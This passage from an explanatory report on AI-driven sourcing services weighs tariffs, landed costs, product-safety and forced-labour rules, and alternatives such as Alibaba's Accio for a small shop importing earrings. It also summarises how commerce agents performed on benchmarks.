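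The contract should cover loss in transit separately. An international treaty, the Montreal Convention, generally caps an airline's liability for lost cargo at about $36 a kilogram. If 200 pairs of earrings weigh 4 kilograms, the airline would owe at most about $144 for a box worth $334. The shop should find out whether Everful covers the rest, and how late a box must be before the shop can cancel for a refund.

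### US tariffs on Chinese goods

Several US duties can apply to Chinese earrings at once. The ordinary duty on most base-metal costume jewellery is 11%. In July 2026, the US government added a tariff on imports from countries that, in its view, fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. It did so under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. The rate on non-exempt Chinese goods is 12.5%, according to *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) by the law firm Torres Trade Law.

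The United States also charges older tariffs on Chinese goods, which it began imposing in 2018 over technology transfer. The rate is 7.5% for many consumer goods. The total duty on the earrings is 31% if all three duties apply, or 23.5% without the older tariff. Which duties apply depends on the exact tariff code, so the shop should get the code from Everful or a broker before it sets a selling price.

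The total may soon rise. On 25 November 2026, the government proposed further tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of overproducing factory goods. These could cover about three-fifths of US imports, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). The proposed rate for most Chinese goods is up to 20%, but importers could subtract the 12.5% they already pay, so the increase would be at most 7.5 points. The older China tariffs would still apply on top, according to the law firm Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026).

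Some products would get a reduced rate of up to 10%, but their importers could end up owing more. Torres Trade Law notes that the proposal doesn't expressly let importers subtract the existing 12.5% from that rate. If both applied in full, importers would owe 22.5%, more than the standard 20%. A separate list of products would be exempt from the new tariff.

If talks with China fail, the government may instead charge up to 40%, a total that again includes the existing 12.5%. Comments on the proposals are due by 5 January 2027 and hearings begin on 25 January, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The government hasn't set a start date, so a shop ordering now for Mother's Day should check whether its quote fixes the duty or lets the seller add any increase later.

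Sending the earrings through another country wouldn't avoid these tariffs, because the tariffs depend on where the earrings were made.

### The landed cost of 200 pieces

Landed cost is the full cost of goods on arrival, including freight, duty, tax and fees. The table shows it for an American shop that acts as importer and pays $1.67 a piece, Everful's average revenue per piece if it reaches its year-end target. The assumed costs are freight of $20 a shipment plus 10 cents a piece, a $30 customs entry charge, and duty at 31% of the price of the goods.

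| | 20 pieces | 200 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $33.40 | $334.00 | $1,670.00 |
| Duty | $10.35 | $103.54 | $517.70 |
| Freight | $22.00 | $40.00 | $120.00 |
| Customs entry | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Total | $95.75 | $507.54 | $2,337.70 |
| Cost per piece | $4.79 | $2.54 | $2.34 |

The 200-piece order costs 52% more than its factory-style price. The proposed 7.5-point increase would raise the cost per piece from $2.54 to $2.66, and the 40% alternative would raise it to about $3.00.

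The fixed $50 fee adds 5 cents a piece to the order of 1,000 but $2.50 a piece to the order of 20, which is more than the earrings themselves cost. The real fee could be higher. Shipments worth more than $2,500, and some worth less, need a formal entry, with a customs bond and a minimum government fee of more than $30. If the whole entry cost $150, the 200-piece order would come to $3.14 a piece.

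Low minimum orders therefore save the gift shop much less if each order crosses the border separately. Most of the fees are charged per shipment, so the shop can reduce the problem by putting 20 styles in one box. Everful could reduce it further by importing thousands of pieces together and dividing them among shops after they clear customs.

Bulk importing could also cut the duty. Customs normally charges duty on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country. If Everful paid a factory $1.00 for a pair of the earrings and imported them itself, the duty would be 31 cents. If the shop bought the same pair for $1.67 and imported it, the duty would be 52 cents, a difference of about $42 on 200 pairs. Everful hasn't said whether it or the shop is the importer.

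The same box would cost less to bring into Europe. Britain and the EU both charge about 4% duty on ordinary costume jewellery, though they include freight in the value. On the same assumptions, duty would be about $15 and the landed cost $2.09 a piece before value added tax (VAT). VAT would add roughly $78 at the 20% rate in Britain or France, and about $86 at Italy's 22%. A VAT-registered shop can normally reclaim the tax. An unregistered shop couldn't, so its cost would rise to about $2.48 a piece in Britain or France.

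### Sending single parcels

Dropshipping used to have a big advantage because many countries let low-value parcels in without duty. That advantage is gone in the United States and has shrunk in the EU.

| Destination | Former or current limit | Rule in December 2026 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $800 | No exemption for Chinese goods since 2 May 2025, or for other countries' goods since 29 August 2025 | Congress's permanent repeal starts on 1 July 2027 |
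| Britain | £135 | No customs duty, but the seller normally charges VAT at checkout | The government has promised to end the exemption by March 2029 |
| France and Italy | €150 | Since 1 July 2026, a flat €3 duty on each type of item in parcels from sellers registered for the EU's import VAT scheme | The EU plans to replace the flat duty with normal rates in 2028 |

The US suspension originally relied on the same emergency powers as the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. On 20 February 2026, the day of the ruling, President Trump signed a new order to keep the suspension in place.

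Suppose the gift shop sells the earrings online and dropships each pair to an American customer. If postage from China costs $6 and customs clearance costs $1 a parcel, each pair costs $9.19 including duty. If the shop imports 200 pairs and posts them itself for $5 each, a pair costs about $7.54. But the shop pays for all 200 pairs upfront, so importing is cheaper only if it sells at least 122. For an untested design, dropshipping may well be the better choice.

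The EU's flat duty is much harder on cheap goods. At $1.17 to the euro, €3 is about $3.50, more than twice the price of the earrings. In a bulk shipment, the duty would be about 7 cents a pair. The EU charges the €3 once for each tariff code in a parcel, so the duty would be €3 on two pairs of similar earrings and €6 on a pair of earrings and a scarf. France and Italy each included a €2 charge on small parcels in their 2026 budgets, and a seller should check whether either applies on top of the EU duty.

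Dropshipping is cheapest in Britain until the exemption there ends. In every market, the shop should know who the importer is before it takes an order. Otherwise the courier may ask the shopper for duty and a handling fee at the door, and a shopper who refuses to pay will probably want a refund from the shop.

### Lead, cadmium and nickel

Cheap jewellery can contain lead and cadmium, which make alloys easier to cast but are poisonous, especially to a child who sucks or swallows a charm. Nickel is common under gold plating and can cause a lasting skin allergy.

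| Metal | US federal rules | EU and British rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 100 parts per million in children's jewellery, and 90 in its paint or similar coatings | 500 parts per million in any part, with exceptions such as crystal glass |
| Cadmium | No general limit for jewellery, but a voluntary standard covers children's | 100 parts per million in metal parts |
| Nickel | No limit | A limit on how much escapes onto the skin |

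American states can be stricter. California, for example, limits lead in adults' jewellery too, to 500 parts per million in most metal parts.

The European nickel limit depends on where the metal touches the body. A post that goes through a pierced ear may release no more than 0.2 micrograms of nickel per square centimetre a week, while the limit for a necklace or bracelet is 0.5. A laboratory leaves the piece in artificial sweat for a week, then tests the liquid for nickel. Plated goods have to stay within the limit for two years of normal use, so the laboratory wears down the plating before the test.

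The shop can't answer these questions from a product listing. The alloy in Everful's own necklace listing, for example, could contain any of the three metals. The shop needs a test report for the same product, made with the same metal and plating, that includes the laboratory's name and the limits it used.

Importers of children's jewellery into the United States must have the product tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, then issue a Children's Product Certificate based on the results. If a test costs $100, it adds 50 cents a piece to an order of 200. A company that sells the same tested product to 20 shops could cut that to a few cents. A rule the commission published in January 2025 requires importers to file the certificate's details electronically with customs from 8 July 2026.

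US law defines a children's product as one designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger, and packaging and advertising help decide whether a product fits that definition. If the gift shop put plain butterfly earrings on a card covered in cartoon animals, different legal limits might apply to the same metal, and the factory's tests for adult jewellery would no longer be enough.

### Who answers for the product

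The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires someone based in the EU to take responsibility for a consumer product's safety. That can be the manufacturer, the importer, a representative appointed in writing or, if none of these is in the EU, a company that stores and ships the goods there. The responsible party's name and contact details must appear on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document, and an online seller must show them on the product page.

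If a shop in Lyon imports the earrings directly, it takes on most of this work as the importer. It has to check that the maker has assessed the risks, keep the documents for ten years and deal with the authorities if something goes wrong. If Everful expands in France and Italy as planned, it will need to tell many such shops who the responsible party is, but it doesn't name one in its announcement. A French or Italian shop should ask for that party's name and postal address before ordering, and shouldn't accept the address of a factory in China.

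British law also treats a company that imports goods into the country as their producer for safety purposes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation instead, so a shop in Leeds that posts earrings to Belfast may need a responsible party in Northern Ireland or the EU.

Customisation can shift responsibility again. If the gift shop sells earrings under its own brand, EU and British law will generally treat it as the manufacturer, even if it has never seen the factory. Putting its name on a card could therefore create more legal work than changing the clasp. An American shop that orders children's jewellery under its own brand should likewise settle in writing who will arrange the tests and sign the certificate.

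### Forced labour

Since 1930, the United States has banned imports made with forced labour. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since 21 June 2022, customs presumes that anything made even partly in Xinjiang, a region in western China, involved forced labour. To get a detained shipment released, the importer must either show that the goods have no link to the region or to companies on a government list, or provide clear and convincing evidence that they were made without forced labour.

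The 12.5% tariff applies to ordinary Chinese earrings, whoever made them. Under the ban, customs can keep out earrings that contain Xinjiang copper even if the importer pays the tariff.

The EU has adopted its own ban on selling goods made with forced labour, wherever they come from, which will apply from 14 December 2027. Britain has no general import ban of this kind. Its Modern Slavery Act requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on forced labour, so the requirement wouldn't affect most gift shops.

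A jewellery seller can't meet these rules just by checking the final factory. A pair of earrings may contain brass from one supplier, plating chemicals from another and glass stones from a third, and may come in a cotton pouch. US officials have made cotton and copper, the main metal in brass, priorities for enforcement. The factory may buy its brass from a trader who mixes metal from several smelters, and may change traders when prices move.

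If each of Everful's 30,000 factories had five suppliers of materials, the company would have up to 150,000 relationships to check, counting only direct suppliers. AI agents could help by collecting invoices and looking for gaps. For example, if a factory had papers for 100 kilograms of brass but shipped 300 kilograms of brass earrings, at least two-thirds of the metal would have come from somewhere else. But even when the invoices match, software can't tell from them whether the metal came from the smelter they name.

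The evidence is harder to afford for small orders. No importer would pay a lawyer to trace the copper in a $334 box, so if customs detained it, the shop would probably lose the goods. Everful could spread the cost by tracing the materials in its best-selling products and reusing the evidence across orders. It hasn't said how far back it traces materials, or whether it refunds a shop whose order customs detains.

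### What the shop still owes its customers

A good contract with Everful can help the gift shop recover its losses, but it doesn't cancel the shop's duties to shoppers and regulators.

Late delivery is the most likely problem for a shop that dropships. Under US rules for online and mail orders, a seller has to ship within the time it advertised, or within 30 days if it gave none. If it can't, it has to let the shopper choose between waiting and a refund. In Britain and the EU, the seller has to deliver within 30 days by default, and it normally bears the loss if a parcel disappears before reaching the shopper. These rules apply to the shop even if the delay is the factory's fault.

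The shop is also the first to answer for faulty goods. French and Italian shoppers have a two-year legal guarantee against the seller. British shoppers normally have 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund, and can ask for a repair or replacement after that. Online shoppers in all three countries can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, except for some sealed goods that are unhygienic to resell once opened. If the gift shop refunds $12 for a pair of earrings that cost it $2.54, a credit from Everful based on a photograph would be much more useful than a right to post them back to China.

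The shop is also responsible for what it tells customers. If it repeats a supplier's false claim that brass earrings are gold or nickel-free, it can still be liable.

In the United States, a retailer that learns a product may be seriously dangerous generally has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, unless it knows that the commission already has the information. It also can't sell a recalled product. British and EU sellers have to stop selling products they know are dangerous and help with recalls. The gift shop should keep each delivery's order and batch numbers so that it can identify which customers bought the clasps if a batch turns out to contain lead.

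## Choosing between Everful and other ways to buy

The service the gift shop uses to buy its earrings heavily affects the work it has to do and its chance of getting money back for faulty pairs, but not what it owes its customers. Everful competes with marketplaces that have added AI agents, AI companies that employ sourcing staff, and human agents that a shop can hire directly. Large companies can also buy software for their own purchasing departments. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

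| Route | What the buyer still does | Who pays the intermediary | Who answers for defects | Orders that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everful | Picks products, approves custom designs, checks deliveries | The buyer, probably through a markup | Everful if its terms make it the seller, otherwise the factory | Small quantities of many styles |
| Marketplace with an AI agent | Chooses the factory, approves payment, often arranges inspection and import | Mostly the suppliers | The factory, though the marketplace may handle disputes | One particular product, if the buyer has time to manage the order |
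| AI service with sourcing staff | Describes the product, picks a quote, approves samples | The buyer, through a fee or markup | The service or the factory, depending on the contract | Custom products in bulk |
| Hired human agent | Sets the specification and budget, supervises the agent | The buyer, usually through a commission | The factory, while the agent answers for its own carelessness | Mixed orders, and goods that someone needs to handle |
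| Software for purchasing departments | Makes the decisions and manages suppliers with its own staff | The buyer, usually through a subscription | The factory, under the buyer's own contract | Large, regular orders |

### Alibaba.com and Accio

Alibaba.com is a marketplace where factories and trading companies sell to businesses around the world. Its AI agent, Accio, began as a search engine for suppliers in November 2024. TechIntelPro's *Alibaba's Accio Agent Redefines Global Trade with AI* (2025) reported that Accio passed two million monthly active users in August 2025. By March 2026 it had more than 10 million, according to Alibaba International, the group's overseas e-commerce arm. A monthly user may only have searched for something, so these figures don't show how many people bought goods.

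A buyer describes a product, and Accio drafts a plan. Once the buyer approves the plan, Accio vets suppliers, asks many of them for quotes and compares the results, according to the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive. The buyer makes the final choice. A newer version, Accio Work, can also negotiate and help with dropshipping, according to TechNode's *Alibaba International launches Accio Work AI agent* (2026). It needs the user's explicit approval for high-stakes actions involving money or access to files, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported.

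On 19 November 2026, the day Everful announced its funding, Alibaba.com made part of Accio free to small and medium-sized businesses across Europe. The free tool, Accio Sourcing Expert in Auto Mode, automates product research, supplier vetting and profit analysis, according to *Alibaba.com Launches "European SME Startup Pack", Making Accio Sourcing Expert Free* (2026). Alibaba.com gave no end date or usage limit for the offer. The German trade publication etailment noted that no one has yet shown measurable savings for buyers.

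The offer puts pressure on Everful just as it expands in Europe. A shop in Lyon can now get a list of suppliers and a profit estimate for free, so Everful has to justify its markup by handling the rest of the purchase. Without Everful, the shop would still have to choose a factory, pay it, and probably arrange its own inspection and import.

Under Alibaba.com's Trade Assurance scheme, a buyer who pays through the platform can claim a refund if goods arrive late or don't match the contract. The contract needs to specify details such as the plating and the clasp, because if it says only "gold earrings", the buyer will struggle to prove that the wrong ones arrived. A buyer who agrees to pay the factory directly generally loses this protection.

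### What the 107-task test measured

Alibaba.com has also published CommerceAgentBench, a test of AI agents based on its own users' work. According to the Chinese AI blogger 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, the team sorted records of 1.6 million conversations into about 200,000 workflows and picked out roughly 2,000 with high commercial value. It kept 107 that it could reproduce and grade clearly, including purchasing, listing products, booking freight, reconciling orders and settling returns.

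In one task, a purchasing manager named Dana returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to choose a supplier for an aluminium laptop stand that day. Dana's requirements are scattered across ten emails, and the quantity changes partway through. Some of the 20 suppliers use several contact names or addresses, and others are separate companies with confusingly similar names. The agent has to find the qualified supplier with the lowest landed cost, flag three emails that ask for payment to a different account, draft a reply and set up a meeting.

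A program then runs 42 checks, in 23 groups, on the mailbox, drafts, calendar and a summary file. If any check fails, the task gets no marks.

Alibaba.com tested 13 models, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 66 of the 107 tasks, or 61.7% (the blogger gives 65 tasks). Only two models scored above 50%, but six did when they ran inside Accio's own software, which suggests that the software around a model matters as well as the model.

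In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, Alibaba.com president Zhang (2026) reports that agents had trouble spotting payment fraud in long email threads, calculating landed costs with several changing parts, and planning multi-leg shipments. They also failed when documents in a dispute contradicted each other. No model was best at every type of task. Zhang recommends letting agents compare suppliers but keeping a person involved in complicated negotiations and unusual compliance questions.

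The scoring makes the agents look less useful than they are, because failing any one group of checks fails the whole task. An agent that passed each of 23 groups 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 63% of such tasks. A person could fix many of the failures in a few minutes. But if the agent missed one email about a new bank account, the shop could lose its whole payment.

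Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so the best score today is probably higher. The test also used simulated systems, and no factory made anything, so it can't measure whether Accio's suppliers deliver on time or whether their clasps hold. Everful's announcement gives no comparable score for its own agents.

Alibaba.com estimated that Accio would complete the same set of tasks for $3.69, compared with $9.27 for OpenAI's Codex and $9.51 for Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Alibaba's Accio Cuts AI Costs for E-Commerce Tasks by Over 50%* (2026). The company called the quality "comparable" but didn't give Accio's score. *Accio开源首个真实电商Agent基准测试*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, notes that the saving is in tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. A shop that ran 100 such tasks a month would save less than $6, so accuracy should matter far more to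 it than price.

### Other marketplaces and staffed services

Made-in-China.com, another marketplace, launched an assistant called SourcingAI in April 2026. It searches 2.5 million suppliers and 110 million listings, according to BriefGlance's *AI Enters the Supply Chain* (2026). Buyers can upload an engineering drawing, which could help a shop that wants its own clasp. Outside firms such as SGS and Bureau Veritas check the suppliers that the marketplace labels "Audited Supplier". The label is more informative than Everful's "vetted", although a factory audit doesn't cover each batch.

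Bloom, a startup in Detroit, runs a marketplace for American manufacturing and is developing AI agents to find suppliers and parts. It raised a $3.6 million seed round and has more than 140 companies as customers, according to Under30CEO. A US shop buying from an American factory would avoid import duty on the finished goods. But Bloom started with electric bikes and scooters and has since moved into drones and robotics, so it is unlikely to help a shop looking for $2 earrings.

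Cavela does much more of the buyer's work. Its AI agents turn a brand's requirements into a full product brief and match it with suppliers, and its staff help collect quotes and manage the order. The company also inspects samples and finished goods on site and arranges freight to the buyer's warehouse. Cavela (2025) announced a $6.6 million seed round and claims it cuts production costs by an average of 35%, but it doesn't say how it calculated that figure or what it charges.

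Cavela has a database of more than 200,000 "vetted" suppliers, over six times as many as Everful, although its seed round was less than a seventh the size of Everful's Series A. The two companies may mean very different things by "vetted", so network size is a poor reason to choose either.

Sourcy, based in Singapore, quotes one price that includes inspection, shipping and duty. It works with more than 4,000 factories and has raised $6.3 million. Sourcy says more than 390 customers have bought a total of $33.4 million of goods through it, or about $86,000 each. At the sales rate Everful is targeting for the end of the year, it would match that total in about four months, if the target counts the full price of goods.

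Cavela and Sourcy seem better suited to a brand ordering thousands of units of its own product than to a gift shop trying ten pairs of each of 20 styles. A brand can spread the cost of a specialist's time over a large order, and it has more to lose from a misunderstanding about the design.

### Human agents and large-company software

A hired sourcing agent often charges 5% to 10% of the order, although some charge a flat fee or set a minimum. At 8%, an agent would earn about $27 on a $334 box of earrings, which wouldn't cover much searching or inspection. Agents make more sense when a shop can combine several products into one order. An agent in Yiwu could visit a dozen stalls in a day, check the clasps by hand and pack everything in one carton.

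Didero and LightSource sell to companies that already have buyers on staff. Didero, which raised a $30 million Series A, has more than 30 manufacturers and distributors as customers. Its agents write to suppliers, track orders and handle exceptions inside the customer's existing systems. Magentic's agents do similar work through email and Microsoft Teams, and the company raised $18 million in September 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Magentic raises $18M to automate industrial operations with AI agents* (2026).

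LightSource, which raised $33 million, helps purchasing teams request quotes and compare bids. Its customers include HelloFresh and Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. LightSource reports that customers have used its software to handle more than $1 billion of spending since 2024 in over 1,100 rounds of buying, or roughly $900,000 a round. A gift shop has no use for such a system, but a retail chain might prefer it to Everful because the chain could keep the factories it already uses and the terms it has negotiated.

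### How payment affects incentives

How an intermediary earns money affects how hard it will work for a lower price. Suppose a hired agent on an 8% commission persuades a factory to take 10% off the $334 order. The shop saves $33.40 on the goods, while the agent loses $2.67 of its commission. A dishonest agent could also take a secret payment from the factory, so the shop should ask to see the factory's own invoice.

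A reseller has a strong reason to bargain because it can keep the whole discount. If Everful got the same 10% off, the shop would benefit only if Everful lowered its own price.

Alibaba.com earns much of its money from suppliers, who pay for memberships and advertising. This keeps Accio cheap for buyers but gives the company a reason to favour suppliers that pay it more. A shop should find out whether advertising affects Accio's recommendations, and include at least one supplier from outside Alibaba.com in its comparison.

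### Does each order give Everful an advantage?

Alex Rankin of January Capital says Everful's world model improves with every order, giving the company a "compounding data advantage". If he is right, new competitors will find it harder to catch up the longer Everful is in business, and the better data should also mean fewer bad orders for shops.

Inspection results are the best evidence for Rankin's view. Suppose a factory ships 5,000 pairs of earrings and 4% have weak clasps. If only one in ten buyers of a faulty pair complains, a marketplace will receive 20 complaints about 200 bad pairs and may think the factory is excellent. Everful could estimate the true defect rate by testing a sample. It could also compare delivery delays at factories that make the same kind of hoop, and send the next order to the best one.

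Marketplaces can see some of these outcomes too. According to *Alibaba.com Unveils AI Mode* (2025), Alibaba.com planned to connect its AI to payments, Trade Assurance and after-sales support, so it could learn from disputes as well as listings. Cavela and Sourcy carry out inspections and can build the same kind of records as Everful. Under30CEO reports that Bloom's chief executive also claims a data advantage that grows with each match.

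Alibaba has far more data overall than Everful. It trained an earlier version of Accio on 1 billion product listings and 50 million supplier profiles, according to TechIntelPro. That is 50 times as many listings as Everful has items. Alibaba.com has verified far fewer suppliers, just over 200,000, according to City AM's *Cocreate Europe*, a promotional article. The listings should help Alibaba match pictures and judge whether a price is reasonable. They are less useful for predicting defects, because sellers write their own listings and leave out problems such as weak clasps.

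More inspections also bring diminishing returns. Halving the 2-point standard error from 200 inspected pieces would take 800 pieces, and halving it again would take 3,200. A competitor that checks a few hundred pieces from a factory will know most of what it needs to know about that factory. Old results become less relevant as the factory changes its staff and materials, so a competitor with the same volume as Everful could close much of the gap within about a year.

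Everful may not be the only way to buy from its best factories, either. It mentions no exclusive agreements in its announcement, and a factory has good reason to sell through Alibaba.com, trading companies and human agents as well. The gift shop could probably find out who makes its earrings and may then be able to order from the factory directly, though it wouldn't have Everful's defect records.

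General AI models make Everful's messaging and bargaining with suppliers easier to copy. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, finding products and negotiating with suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, increasing its starting money about 14-fold, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Reliable records of real factories could help correct that weakness. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, got lower prices as it placed repeat orders, so a shop's own purchase history could give an ordinary AI agent some of the learning that Everful advertises.

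Everful probably has a useful advantage at its busiest factories and very little at the thousands it seldom uses. Each extra inspection adds less than the one before, so the data itself doesn't compound, but the business could if better orders attract more customers, who then pay for more inspections. Everful could test this by publishing refunds per 1,000 orders for factories with few, some and many past inspections. If refunds for similar products fell sharply as inspections increased, Rankin's argument would be much stronger.

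### Is Everful a middleman?

Everful stands between factories and shops, so it is a middleman too, but it could still save shops money by replacing several others.

Suppose a pair of earrings leaves the factory at $1.00 and passes through three firms that each add 25%. The shop pays $1.95, ignoring freight and duty. If Everful charged $1.67 for the same pair, its markup would be 67%, but the shop would still save about 14%. If the earrings had passed through only two firms, the shop would have paid $1.56, and Everful would be more expensive. The saving depends on how the shop buys now, so a promise of "factory prices" is not very useful.

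Middlemen also do work that someone has to take over. A domestic wholesaler imports the goods, pays the duty, holds the stock and can replace a faulty pair within days. If Everful ships from China and makes the gift shop the importer, the shop will take on part of that work. Everful would replace the wholesaler much more fully if it imported in bulk and kept popular styles in American and European warehouses.

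### A trial the shop could run

The gift shop can answer most of these questions by sending the same specification to two or three places, such as Everful, a factory found with Accio, and its usual wholesaler. A plain bow stud from existing stock would suit this test better than a custom design, because all three could supply something similar.

Under30CEO recommends a one-page specification that covers materials, quantity, acceptable variation in size, and delivery date, so that a supplier can quote without a phone call. The shop should also ask every seller the same questions about capacity, delivery time, minimum order, quality checks and payment terms. It should order from each in the same week and avoid the period around Chinese New Year (6 February in 2027), when many factories close.

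The shop should time each order from when it sends the specification until the earrings are ready to sell. The owner should also record all the time spent working on the order, including messages and customs forms. One person should check every pair, ideally without knowing which seller it came from. The shop should send each seller photographs of any real faults on the day it finds them, then record how long the seller took to answer, how much it refunded and who paid for returns.

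The results below are invented. They assume prices of $1.67 a pair from Everful and $1.20 from the factory, with each order shipped separately. Both use the rates for duty, freight and the customs entry charge from the landed-cost example for an American shop. The wholesaler charges $4 a pair, delivered.

| Result for 50 pairs | Everful | Factory found with Accio | Local wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
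| Landed cost | $164 | $134 | $200 |
| Days to delivery | 16 | 30 | 3 |
| Defective pairs | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Hours spent | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Complaint | $5 refunded after 4 days | No refund | $4 refunded the next day |
| Full cost per sellable pair | $3.92 | $5.75 | $4.26 |

The last row adds the owner's time at $25 an hour, subtracts the refund and divides by the number of good pairs. The factory has the lowest landed cost but the highest final cost per good pair, because five hours of the owner's time add $125. The wholesaler costs 34 cents a pair more than Everful but delivers 13 days sooner, which may be worth the extra money just before Mother's Day.

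The difference between three defects and five could easily be luck. The shop would need to check about 700 pairs from each seller to reliably tell a 6% defect rate from a 10% one. A small trial is better for spotting a seller that sends the wrong product, misses the date by weeks or ignores a complaint.

The cheaper option can change with order size. If the shop bought 500 pairs with the same hours, defect rates and refund policies, the full cost would fall to $2.49 a pair with Everful and $2.25 with the factory. The factory becomes cheaper at about 245 pairs. It could also be cheaper for a small repeat order, since the owner has already found it and agreed the details. If a second order of 50 pairs took only one hour, the factory's earrings would cost $3.52 a pair, 40 cents less than Everful's.
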